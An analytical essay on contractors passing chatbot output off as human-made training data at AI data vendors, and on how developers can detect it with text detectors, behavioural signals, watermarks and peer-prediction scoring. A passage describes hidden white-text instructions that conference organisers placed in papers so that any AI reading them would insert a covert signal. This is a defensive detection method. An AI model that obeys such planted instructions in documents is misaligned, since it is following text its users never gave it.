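In June 2025, Sam Blum of Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme that was supposed to employ experts in the relevant fields. Bulba was a codename for Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts Blum's finding that, for 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents termed spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". These thought processes were presumably written-out reasoning that was meant to come from an expert.

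The published accounts give no figure for how much of the spam came from a model. Even a precise spam rate would not provide one, because "spammers" included both people who typed nonsense by hand and people who pasted in fluent answers from ChatGPT. There was enough AI-generated text that supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect it. A former Remotasks manager in charge of reviewing and approving contributors' work recalled that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's own team. That figure is one person's recollection of how many spammers arrived, and it can't be used to tell how many of them used ChatGPT.

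The former manager also said that clients required certain degrees for some projects, but nobody checked whether contributors had them. Arnold (2025), in *AI Management*, quotes a former contributor who told Inc. that the programme had "no authentication at the beginning". Former contractors said that many spammers were paid anyway because there were too few staff to catch them all. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

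Scale's attempts to stop the spam were crude. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a rule shuts out honest workers in those countries, while spammers can get around it with a VPN. It may also encourage the trade in accounts. AlgorithmWatch describes how people with US or European accounts can hire someone in another country to do the tasks and then split the pay. After a ban, a Kenyan who would have worked under their own name has more reason to accept such an arrangement, and the vendor's records will then show the wrong person and country for work that a human did.

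A Scale spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything went to customers. He thus accepted that contributors submitted spam and disputed only that Google received it. He could be right, since a vendor can pay for an item and discard it after a later check. But if there were too few people to find the spammers, it is hard to see how the safeguards could have caught nearly all of their work.

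The evidence that contractors' credentials were false is stronger than the evidence that their work was AI-generated. Techmeme's *Internal docs*, which summarizes Blum's report, mentions unqualified contractors and shoddy work, but not AI-generated text. An unqualified person's honest guess may have been no more useful than ChatGPT's to a developer that ordered an expert's reasoning.

*Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT* (Rollet, 2025), a Business Insider article, describes the use of ChatGPT's answers in Scale's work to improve Google's chatbot. Scale and Google say that the answers served as a comparison and that Google did not train on them. If so, this was not laundering, because Google knew that ChatGPT had written them. The practice could still make laundering harder to spot, because a worker who has to improve on a ChatGPT answer may borrow some of its wording,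 and the result may then look AI-generated even though a person wrote it.

Business Insider also reviewed 85 Scale documents, many of them open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, one file was titled "move all cheating taskers", and the documents also referred to contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". So Scale pursued people it suspected of cheating, and sometimes accused the wrong ones. The kind of cheating is unclear from the title, and could have been anything from using ChatGPT to sharing an account.

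### Contractors who work on OpenAI's models

The second case is more recent and is mainly about AI use. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), the news site 404 Media obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked through Mercor. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

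An earlier article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), describes one of these projects. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between ChatGPT and its users, then rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, for instance for being too sycophantic. Some conversations contain sensitive personal information. A contractor who pasted one into an outside chatbot would be passing a stranger's private messages to another company, as well as selling a model's judgement as their own.

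Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. The instructions also ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Scale's supervisors, by contrast, had been advised to use ZeroGPT, a different tool with a similar name.

Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and work finished very quickly, rather than using a detector. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell the worker why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. As a result, an honest worker who writes quickly and uses many em dashes may never learn what they need to explain. One contractor admitted using AI and showed 404 Media what they presented as their termination letter, which referred to problems with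 the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs over AI use. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. These remarks show that the problem is not limited to a few people, but they do not give a rate. Suppose a project dismisses 200 of its 10,000 contractors for using AI. About 2% of the contractors were using it if reviewers caught almost all of them, but 20% were if reviewers caught one in ten.

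Another contractor said that people often post examples in Slack channels to ask whether they are AI-generated, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post only examples that already look suspicious, and the answers are other contractors' opinions. Some of the people who lost their jobs may also have used only light assistance, since even Grammarly is banned for reviewers.

Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The contractors' accounts support the claim that dismissals happen. Mercor's statement does not cover what it does with the work those people had already submitted, which matters more to the developer than the dismissals.

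A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They were unsure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

That contractor made every choice without AI, so an accurate provenance record would describe the labels as human, even though they were worthless or harmful. When there are two answers, choosing at random picks the better one half the time, and deliberately choosing the worse one roughly cancels out someone else's honest label. A developer would have been better off with a chatbot's labels. This supports the view that quality matters more than origin, at least to the extent that a vendor that checks only for AI will miss some of the worst data it sells.

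### Outlier and other vendors

Accounts from Outlier also describe workers using AI. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news report, says a New Scientist investigation found that many people paid to train the most advanced models break company rules by using chatbots such as ChatGPT to do the work. A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes what appears to be the same investigation. A worker given the name Alice feels no guilt about using ChatGPT, and says that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught because anyone else can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. If she is right, reviewers who look for em dashes mostly catch careless workers, and the number of dismissals is a poor guide to how many others use AI.

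Another worker, called Bob, secretly used AI for his tasks at Outlier and was then promoted to a role catching people who did that. He searched for signs of chatbots in screenshots that the monitoring tool Hubstaff took at random intervals. He said that management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning".

Bob's remark is the closest thing to public evidence that a vendor knowingly allowed AI use, but it is weak because it comes from one pseudonymous person who had broken the rules himself. He also doesn't say what management tolerated, which may have been only light assistance or something the client had agreed to. If managers let workers generate whole answers with AI while Scale sold those answers to clients as human-made, that would be fraud, but nobody has published evidence of it.

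There seem to be no comparable leaks about AI use at Surge AI, Turing or Handshake, three other companies that sell data work to AI developers. This is only weak evidence in their favor, since a dishonest company can also avoid leaks by keeping its secrets well. Scale may look worse than its rivals partly because it left so many of its files open to the public.

No developer seems to have publicly sued a vendor for selling synthetic data as human-made. The known lawsuits against vendors concern how they treat workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action alleging that Surge wrongly classed its annotators as independent contractors, denying them a minimum wage, overtime and breaks. The lawsuits against Mercor are about its data breach and its handling of workers' information. Mercor denies wrongdoing, according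 to The Jerusalem Post.

There is also no clear case of a developer leaving a vendor for that reason. OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale days after Meta's investment, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Google's departure also followed that deal. The spam in the Bulba programme had peaked more than a year earlier. Google may have received little of it, not known about it, or decided that Scale was still worth using.

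### Misconduct, negligence or fraud

The evidence is strong for misconduct by workers, fairly good for negligence by one vendor, and missing for fraud.

| Case | Misconduct by workers | Negligence by the vendor | Fraud by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's Bulba programme | Well supported by documents and former workers | Likely in checking credentials, disputed in filtering out AI text | No public evidence |
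| OpenAI projects, including Mercor's | Well supported, with one direct admission | Not established, since reviewers look for AI use and Mercor removes people | No public evidence |
| Outlier | Admitted by one pseudonymous worker | Suggested by the same worker | Would depend on what managers allowed and what clients knew |

Whether a vendor is negligent or fraudulent can depend on what it does after it catches a contractor submitting chatbot output as human work. Suppose reviewers conclude that five recent items, out of 300 a contractor has submitted, came from a chatbot. The vendor now has good reason to doubt the other 295, and it could recheck them, withdraw them or warn the developer. If it removes the contractor but leaves the 295 in the dataset as human work, it is at least negligent. It may also be committing fraud, since English and American courts can treat a statement as fraudulent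 if the person making it did not care whether it was true.

The lack of evidence for fraud is only mildly reassuring. Vendors have a motive, as the earlier rubric example showed. Nearly all the public evidence comes from workers, who see what they and their colleagues submit but not what the vendor discards, adds or delivers.

### Why so little is public

Workers have good reason to keep quiet. The Communications Workers of America report that data workers fear breaking restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The contractors who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously because they lacked permission to talk to the press. Workers who used AI would also have to admit breaking the rules, and many workers do not know who the client is.

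Anonymous accounts are difficult to check, and some come from people who have fallen out with the company. Arnold makes this point about the Bulba story and advises some caution when a former worker describes a large and profitable business. The internal documents help because they do not depend on anyone's memory or feelings about the company. But a rule in a manual is evidence only that the vendor worried about a problem, and does not establish how often the problem occurred or how well the rule worked.

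Developers know more than workers about the data they received, but have even less reason to publicise it. Announcing that a vendor had sold them synthetic data would suggest that they had trained models on it and that their checks had failed. It would also reveal to rivals which vendors they use and what they were buying. Developers can avoid this by getting a refund or quietly ending the contract. As a result, an honest vendor that loses business to a dishonest one may never find out why. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent, because a vendor caught by one developer can keep its reputation with the others.

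### Records that would settle the question

For the Bulba programme, the most useful record would be a list of the items supervisors judged to be AI-generated, matched against what Scale delivered to Google. If Scale removed nearly all those items, its defence is largely right. If it delivered many of them without telling Google, that would be strong evidence of fraud. If nobody kept such a list, Scale could hardly know whether its safeguards had worked. Google could also recheck the data it received, though it would need a better test than ZeroGPT to find what the supervisors had missed.

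For OpenAI's projects, Mercor and the other vendors could publish how many contractors they employed, how many they removed for AI use, how many of those removals they later reversed, and what they did with each removed contractor's earlier work. They should report removals for using AI to correct grammar separately from removals for using it to generate answers. OpenAI would also have to test the reviewers with items of known origin to learn how many cases of AI use they miss.

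Fraud by a vendor would be easier to find in its accounts than in its data. A vendor that delivered 1,000 rubrics taking about ten hours each should have paid for roughly 10,000 hours of work. If its payroll shows 6,500 hours, as many as 350 rubrics may not have been written by its workers, although the workers may also have been quick. Large bills for model use would add to the suspicion, but vendors also use models to check human work, so an auditor would need to see the vendor's prompts.

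Whether a vendor misled a developer also depends on what their contract promised. It might guarantee that a person wrote every word, or only that a qualified person approved the result. If the contract has no terms on AI use, the developer may have paid for human work that the vendor never promised to provide. Developers have these contracts, the delivered data and any record of refunds, and they could publish totals across all their vendors without naming any of them.

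## Whether buyers can tell human work from model output

A developer that doubts a vendor can start by testing the data it has already received. Detectors now make few mistakes in recognising long passages written entirely by a model. They do much worse when a person and a model wrote the text together, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from a single A-or-B label about whether a person or a model chose it.

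### Detectors that read the text

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Text written by one model tends to be more predictable to another than human writing is. These detectors don't need training examples, but they work less well on newer models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on academic peer reviews. The best caught nearly all the reviews that two older models had written from scratch, but only about 70% of those from a newer and more varied set of models.

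Other detectors, such as the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, learn from large collections of human and model text. General chatbots have recently caught up with them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared them on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the texts that a model had written entirely. Of 9,687 English texts of reliably human origin, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but the finding that general chatbots match its product is unlikely to help the company sell it.

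A smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had similar results. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on new text from recent models. With so few human texts, though, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

These results are far better than earlier ones. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, while the best model of November 2026 was right 94% of the time. Checking is also cheap for a developer buying rubrics at $860 each. At list prices, 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $27 to check with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

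However, none of these studies tested rubrics, which are mostly lists of short, formulaic statements. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability of LLM-Generated Texts* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) found that a trained detector struggled with short texts and with prose containing computer code. It also found that RLHF made a model's output easier to detect, because the output became longer and more repetitive.

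A low false-positive rate on old text also doesn't guarantee a low rate on new text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on academic abstracts. Neither flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 15% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%. Many of these authors may have used AI. But Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from AI use and how much from the way theologians write.

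Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a test of GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. A vendor in a dispute could therefore choose the detector that suited it, unless the contract named one.

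Sellers can also deliberately disguise model output, and estimates of how well this works differ widely. Saha and colleagues found that after a commercial rewriting tool had processed model-written reviews, Pangram still labelled 93% of them as AI or mixed, and GPTZero labelled 87% as AI. Karr and colleagues found that both detectors flagged fewer than 4% of disguised abstracts. The two teams used different texts and cut-offs, which may explain part of the gap. Buyers can expect text detectors to catch careless disguises much more reliably than careful ones.

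### Text that people and models write together

Saha and colleagues started with human reviews from 2017 and earlier, and had LLMs produce versions with different amounts of human input.

| Who did what | Share Pangram labelled as AI | Share GPTZero labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the whole review | 0% | 1% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A person supplied the main points and a model wrote them up | 92.6% | 89.4% |
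| A model wrote the whole review | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The third row could cause trouble in data work. A lawyer might decide what a good answer about a lease must contain, then have a model write this up as a rubric. The expert judgement is human, but the detectors will probably flag the rubric, just as they would if a chatbot had supplied the judgement too.

A developer that forbids all AI use also needs to detect human writing polished with AI. Pangram would miss most of these breaches, since it labelled 75% of the polished reviews as human. GPTZero labelled only about 10% as human and most of the rest as "mixed", but penalizing people for a "mixed" label risks punishing some who used no AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when researchers counted mixed labels and accepted low-confidence ones.

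How often detectors flag polished human writing depends heavily on what polishing means. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model "refine", and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Their prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting punctuation. Saha's team told the models to preserve the content and discarded versions that were more than a quarter longer than the original. A contract that allows "light editing" without defining it could therefore leave an honest worker with anywhere from about a 3% to an 80% chance of being flagged.

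The newest models can also try to judge where the ideas came from, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plot. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from AI in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. This is promising for catching workers who rewrite a chatbot's rubric by hand, but rubrics may be harder to judge. They leave an author far less freedom than a plot does, since two competent lawyers should list many of the same points.

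### Signs of how the worker produced the text

Behavioural checks examine how an answer was entered rather than its wording. The web page where people enter their answers can record whether someone pasted text, switched to another tab, typed in an odd rhythm or finished impossibly fast. Whoever runs the page holds these records, so a developer that receives only a finished file can't check them unless the vendor passes them on. The monitoring also burdens workers.

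Prolific's LLM check combines more than 15 such signals. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of flagged answers involved an LLM, and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using it for very short answers, or for tasks that require outside research or sources. That rules out much expert data work, because a lawyer writing a rubric has good reason to look up a statute and paste in a clause. The check is on by default in AI Task Builder, Prolific's tool for setting up data tasks, but buyers can't use it to check tasks without written answers.

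Checks that rely on a single signal are less reliable. Prolific warns in *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* that home-made checks of typing speed or screen focus wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Blocking paste also has drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the answers were useless, such as "yes" to an open question, and 14% arrived without the usual keystroke record.

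For now, automated agents are easier to recognise than people who consult a chatbot. In Prolific's tests, people moved the mouse about 85 times per page, while most agents moved it six to ten times. Mouse tracking caught 94% of the agents' surveys and wrongly flagged 4% of people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but wrongly flagged 29% of people. Prolific's own bot check made no mistakes, but the test covered only five agents, so its accuracy on other agents is uncertain.

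Outsiders can do little to confirm the figures for the LLM check. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* attributes them to "extensive internal testing", and Gordon's article doesn't give the number of answers tested or the share that came from an LLM. Prolific also doesn't view customers' submissions, which protects privacy but leaves it no direct way to see how often the check is wrong in ordinary use. An independent team could test the check on answers collected under supervision, so that their origin is known.

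### What a flag is worth

Even if Prolific's false-positive rate is right, its check's precision will not be the same in every project. Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 submissions, and the check catches 90% of LLM use and wrongly flags 0.6% of honest work.

| Share of submissions that used an LLM | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 59 | 60% |
| 5% | 450 | 57 | 89% |
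| 15% | 1,350 | 51 | 96% |
| 33% | 2,970 | 40 | 99% |

When fewer people cheat, there are fewer correct flags but about as many false ones. If 1% of people cheat, two in five accusations would be wrong. A vendor that deters LLM use should therefore trust each flag less than before.

By the same arithmetic, if both of Prolific's published figures come from the same set of answers, at least 31% of the answers in its test must have involved an LLM. That minimum assumes the check caught every LLM answer. If it caught 90% of them, the share would be 34%. Both shares are far above the 5% to 15% that seems plausible for screened workers who know that LLMs are forbidden.

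A detector with Pangram's error rates would do much better if no text mixed human and model writing. If 100 of 10,000 texts came from a model and people wrote the rest unaided, it would catch about 97 and wrongly flag perhaps one. But if 2,000 of the honest workers had used a model to polish their text, as their contract allowed, and the false-positive rate on those texts was 3.1%, the detector would wrongly flag another 62 and its precision would fall to about 61%.

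Human reviewers do poorly by this standard. In a study of online questionnaires, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found that people could tell whether a person or an AI had written a text 76% of the time. If they were equally good at recognising both, and 5% of 10,000 texts were written by AI, they would correctly flag 380 texts and wrongly flag 2,280, so only one accusation in seven would be right. Professional reviewers may be better, and they can ask a worker to explain an answer, but there seems to be no comparable figure for them or for text from today's models. The 2026 evidence makes the ban on detectors in the instructions for OpenAI's reviewers hard to defend for long texts that are supposed to be free of AI.

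### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company builds into its model's output. In a simple version, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured halves. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 of them by chance, and would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 texts. In a text of only 20 words, the same proportion would turn up by chance 13% of the time.

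Watermarking needs the cooperation of the company whose model the worker used. Xu and Zubiaga point out that a watermark works only if someone adds it when the model generates the text, and that malicious users can avoid it. If one popular model has a watermark and another doesn't, the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a human wrote the text.

Buyers can sometimes detect model output by hiding instructions in the documents they give workers. Saha and colleagues describe how the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, hid white text in the papers they sent to reviewers. The text instructed any AI system reading the paper to include a covert signal in its review. The method limits the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews, so a match is strong evidence of AI use. It fails if the hidden text doesn't reach the model or the model doesn't follow it. A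 blind worker's screen reader might also read the instruction aloud.

A watermark cannot fit into a single A-or-B label, because the model would have to change its answer to leave a mark.

### Why a label carries no style

Text detectors combine evidence from hundreds of word choices, but a multiple-choice label records only one choice, and a person and a chatbot may well make the same one.

In the earlier example, honest workers match a popular chatbot's labels 70% of the time, and workers who copy it match 95% of the time. If 10% of workers copy it, one matching label raises the probability that a worker is copying from 10% to only 13%, while 20 matches in a row raise it to 98%. But if this worker's honest labels would match the chatbot's 90% of the time, the same 20 matches raise it to only 25%. A buyer who ranks workers by how often they agree with a chatbot will therefore accuse some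 honest workers whose own labels are similar to the chatbot's.

A detector can get more evidence from labels by looking for a chatbot's known biases, such as a preference for long or complicated answers. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on labels and on features of the answers being compared, such as length, vocabulary and style. For preferences between two answers, its F1 score was 64% with one label and 85% with 16 labels from the same source. F1 combines the share of LLM labels caught with the share of flags that were right, and the study's guessing baselines scored about 50%.

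On conference reviews that scored papers on five criteria, the detector's F1 was 97%, but it fell to 72% when the detector was given only one criterion. Developers can therefore make their data easier to audit by asking for several ratings on a fine scale, though workers need longer to produce them. The detector has to be trained on examples of both human and LLM labels. Its F1 fell from 99.8% to 66.9% on one dataset when the labels came from a mixture of LLMs. LLMs whose answers people liked better were also harder to detect, so newer models will probably make this approach less effective.

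### Scoring workers against one another

Peer prediction scores workers by statistical relations among their answers when the correct answers are unknown. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which applies the method to language models instead of workers, explains that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen think the biggest practical barrier is the usual assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Chatbots create another barrier, because the answers of two workers who copy the same model predict each other extremely well.

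Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, deal with this by rewarding only the agreement that an LLM's labels cannot explain. In their model, each question has a true answer, Y, unknown to the buyer. Worker i can put in the effort to form a judgement, Xᵢ, or get a label, Zᵢ, from an LLM with little effort. The buyer sees only what the worker submits, but can put the same questions to an LLM to get its own labels, Z.

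Xᵢ and Zᵢ are related only through the true answer, whereas two workers' LLM labels may also share quirks because similar models are trained on similar data. The method is mainly meant for "naive strategies," the paper's term for answering some questions honestly and guessing or copying an LLM on the rest.

The buyer first groups the questions by its own LLM's label, k. Within each group, it works out which pairs of answers, h and l, two workers give to the same question more often than chance would produce:

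Δ(h, l, k) = P(h and l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

If Δ is positive, the pair counts as agreement and T(h, l, k) is 1. Otherwise T is 0. With A-or-B labels, agreement usually means that both workers chose the same letter.

To score worker i, the buyer picks a question q that i answered and a random colleague j who answered it too. It also picks another question, q′, that j answered and that received the same LLM label. If xᵢ(q) is worker i's answer to q, then

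score = T(xᵢ(q), xⱼ(q), k) − T(xᵢ(q), xⱼ(q′), k)

The buyer averages this over i's questions, weighting each group by its share of all the questions. The second term removes agreement that arises only because one answer is common. Someone who always chooses A agrees with colleagues as often across different questions as on the same one, so they score zero on average.

For example, suppose that on the questions where the buyer's LLM chose A, two honest workers both choose A 60% of the time, both choose B 20% of the time and split evenly on the rest. Each chooses A 70% of the time, so one worker's answer to one question would match the other's answer to a different question 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Suppose also that a worker who copies the same LLM gets A 95% of the time, with the exceptions falling at random.

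| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| One honest, one copying the buyer's LLM | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Two copying the buyer's LLM | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| Two copying a model the buyer has not sampled | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

The new score ranks the two copiers in the third row below the honest pair, while simple agreement would rank them above. In the last row, the unsampled model chooses A on 80% of these questions and always gives both workers the same answer, so the method rewards them for cheating.

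Zhang, Pang and colleagues show that an honest worker's expected score measures how much two honest judgements have in common once the LLM's label is known:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, x′ | z) − P(x | z) × P(x′ | z)|

The first sum runs over the LLM's labels and the second over pairs of answers. When T is 0 or 1, the expected score is half of I, although the paper states that the two are equal. In the example, I is 0.44 for the questions shown and the score is 0.22. The error doesn't change who scores higher.

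### When honesty earns the best score

A guarantee against every kind of cheating needs two strong assumptions. First, a cheating worker's LLM labels must add almost no information about the true answer beyond what the buyer's own LLM labels provide. Second, two cheating workers' labels must have almost nothing in common beyond what they share with the buyer's LLM labels. The paper proves that if the second assumption fails, workers can sometimes score higher by combining their own judgement with a chatbot's than by being honest.

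Buyers can tell human work from model output produced by naive strategies if, after accounting for the buyer's labels, two honest workers' answers have more in common than the answers of two LLMs or of an LLM and an honest worker.

The researchers tested this on two collections of human labels. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of model answers on a five-point scale, with two ordinary workers and two experts judging each pair. Five LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each labelled the same items three times.

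The strong assumptions failed. The weaker one generally held when the buyer sampled the same model the cheats used. In comparisons of pairs of LLMs with pairs of people, the only exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 labels still had more in common (0.256) than two people's labels did (0.225). This is worrying because developers buy preference labels for RLHF and GPT-4 was the strongest model tested.

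The team tested whether the score could find cheats by replacing some real workers with simulated ones who copied an LLM, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. Each type made up as much as 20% of the crowd. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

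With GPT-4 copiers in the preference data, the new score reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary peer prediction and 0.68 for a standard statistical method of estimating each worker's reliability. It was also more consistent, with an AUC of at least 0.77 in nine crowds out of ten. The equivalent figure for ordinary peer prediction was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. On the three comment-labelling tasks, the new score reached 0.85 to 0.94, only 0.01 or 0.02 above the best rival. On the preference data with GPT-3.5 copiers, the standard method did better, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91 for the new score. The new score usually beat ordinary peer prediction even when LLM labels were sampled for only half of the questions.

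An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing individual workers. If the scores of honest workers and cheats followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of honest workers would catch about 43% of cheats. Among 1,000 workers of whom 100 cheat, it would flag 43 cheats and 45 honest workers. The "honest" workers in the experiment may have included some cheats, which would make the measured AUC lower than the true one.

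### What the score would miss

The most obvious gap in this method is that a worker may copy from a model the buyer has not sampled. The paper suggests calculating the score separately with each likely model's labels and keeping the lowest. Honest workers should score well whichever model the buyer uses, while copiers should score badly on at least one. This worked in simulations in which copiers chose between two LLMs, both of which the buyer had sampled.

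If workers also write comments, the comments may help the buyer decide which models to sample. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of texts from other companies' models. It almost never identified the exact version of a 2026 model.

A few people copying an unsampled model gain little, because they are mostly paired with honest workers. If such a copier scores 0.05 when paired with an honest worker in the example, copying scores higher than honest work only once about 39% of the crowd uses the same unsampled model. If every copier uses a different model, their answers have less in common, and older methods can flag them as unusual.

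The method also fails on easy questions. If honest workers almost always choose the same answer as the LLM, there is no agreement left to reward, and everyone scores close to zero. One person could also exploit the method by submitting the same honest labels from two accounts, which would earn 0.42 in the example whenever the buyer compared those accounts.

Vendors are harder to check than workers, because the buyer needs several workers' labels for each question and a truthful record of who gave each label. A vendor that generates 30% of the labels and spreads them evenly over its workers' names would lower every worker's score from 0.22 to about 0.11, so no worker would stand out. The buyer would notice only if it knew how honest people would score on those questions, since contentious questions can also lower scores.

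### How to test a buyer's audit

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a buyer can audit a whole delivered dataset. For a convincing test, independent researchers would need data of known origin, which they could collect from supervised experts, as in the proposed study of vendors. They would then assemble batches in which 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the items were synthetic, and include some items that people had written and a model had polished.

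The buyer should receive only what a vendor normally delivers and commit to an estimate for each batch before learning the truth. A second round could add keystroke records and worker identities to show how much they help. Some of the synthetic items should come from models released after the buyer last adjusted its checks. A separate team should also try to get synthetic batches past those checks.

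The clean batches matter as much as the contaminated ones. To show with 95% confidence that a check wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of honest batches, the researchers would need to run it on about 60 clean batches and have none rejected. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest item in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 human items with none flagged. If all of these items were rubrics at $860 each, the pay would total about $2.6 million, a small sum compared with what developers spend on human data. The researchers would have to repeat at least part of the test as new models came out.

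## What laundering does to preference labels and red-team data

A copied preference label shows almost no sign of where it came from, so some laundered labels will probably get past a buyer's checks and into a reward model. The harm they do depends partly on whether the model that produced them keeps making the same mistakes, and partly on whether the developer is paying for correct answers or for people's opinions.

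### Ten raters, four of them copying

Suppose ten raters compare the same two answers, and each picks the better one 70% of the time. If they make mistakes independently, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Now suppose four of them copy the same model, which is also right 70% of the time. Ten raters form 45 pairs, and in six of them both raters are copiers, who always agree. Average agreement rises to (6 × 100% + 39 × 58%) ÷ 45, or about 64%.

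A buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will think the second group is better. Each copier also looks better individually, agreeing with the other nine raters 72% of the time on average, compared with 58% for an honest rater. A vendor that drops the raters who agree least with the others will drop honest raters first.

The labels nevertheless contain less information. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for how many independent raters a group is worth:

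n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example, the correlation is 1 for six pairs and 0 for the other 39, so ρ is 0.133 and the ten labels are worth about 4.5 independent ones. The labels from the six honest raters are worth six on their own, so the developer would be better off without the copies.

| Who labels | Average agreement | Independent labels | Majority vote is right |
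|---|---|---|---|
| Ten honest raters | 58% | 10 | 90% |
| Six honest raters and four copying a model that is right 70% of the time | 64% | 4.5 | 78% |
| The six honest raters alone | 58% | 6 | 84% |
| Six honest raters and four copying a model that is right 90% of the time | 68% | 4.5 | 92% |

The last column assumes that a coin toss settles ties. In the bottom row, copying a much more accurate model improves the vote despite the lost independence, which supports the view that quality matters more than origin. But a model's advantage depends on the kind of label. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of preference data. On a general benchmark, the three agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open models. On a safety dataset, the figures were 71% and 65%.

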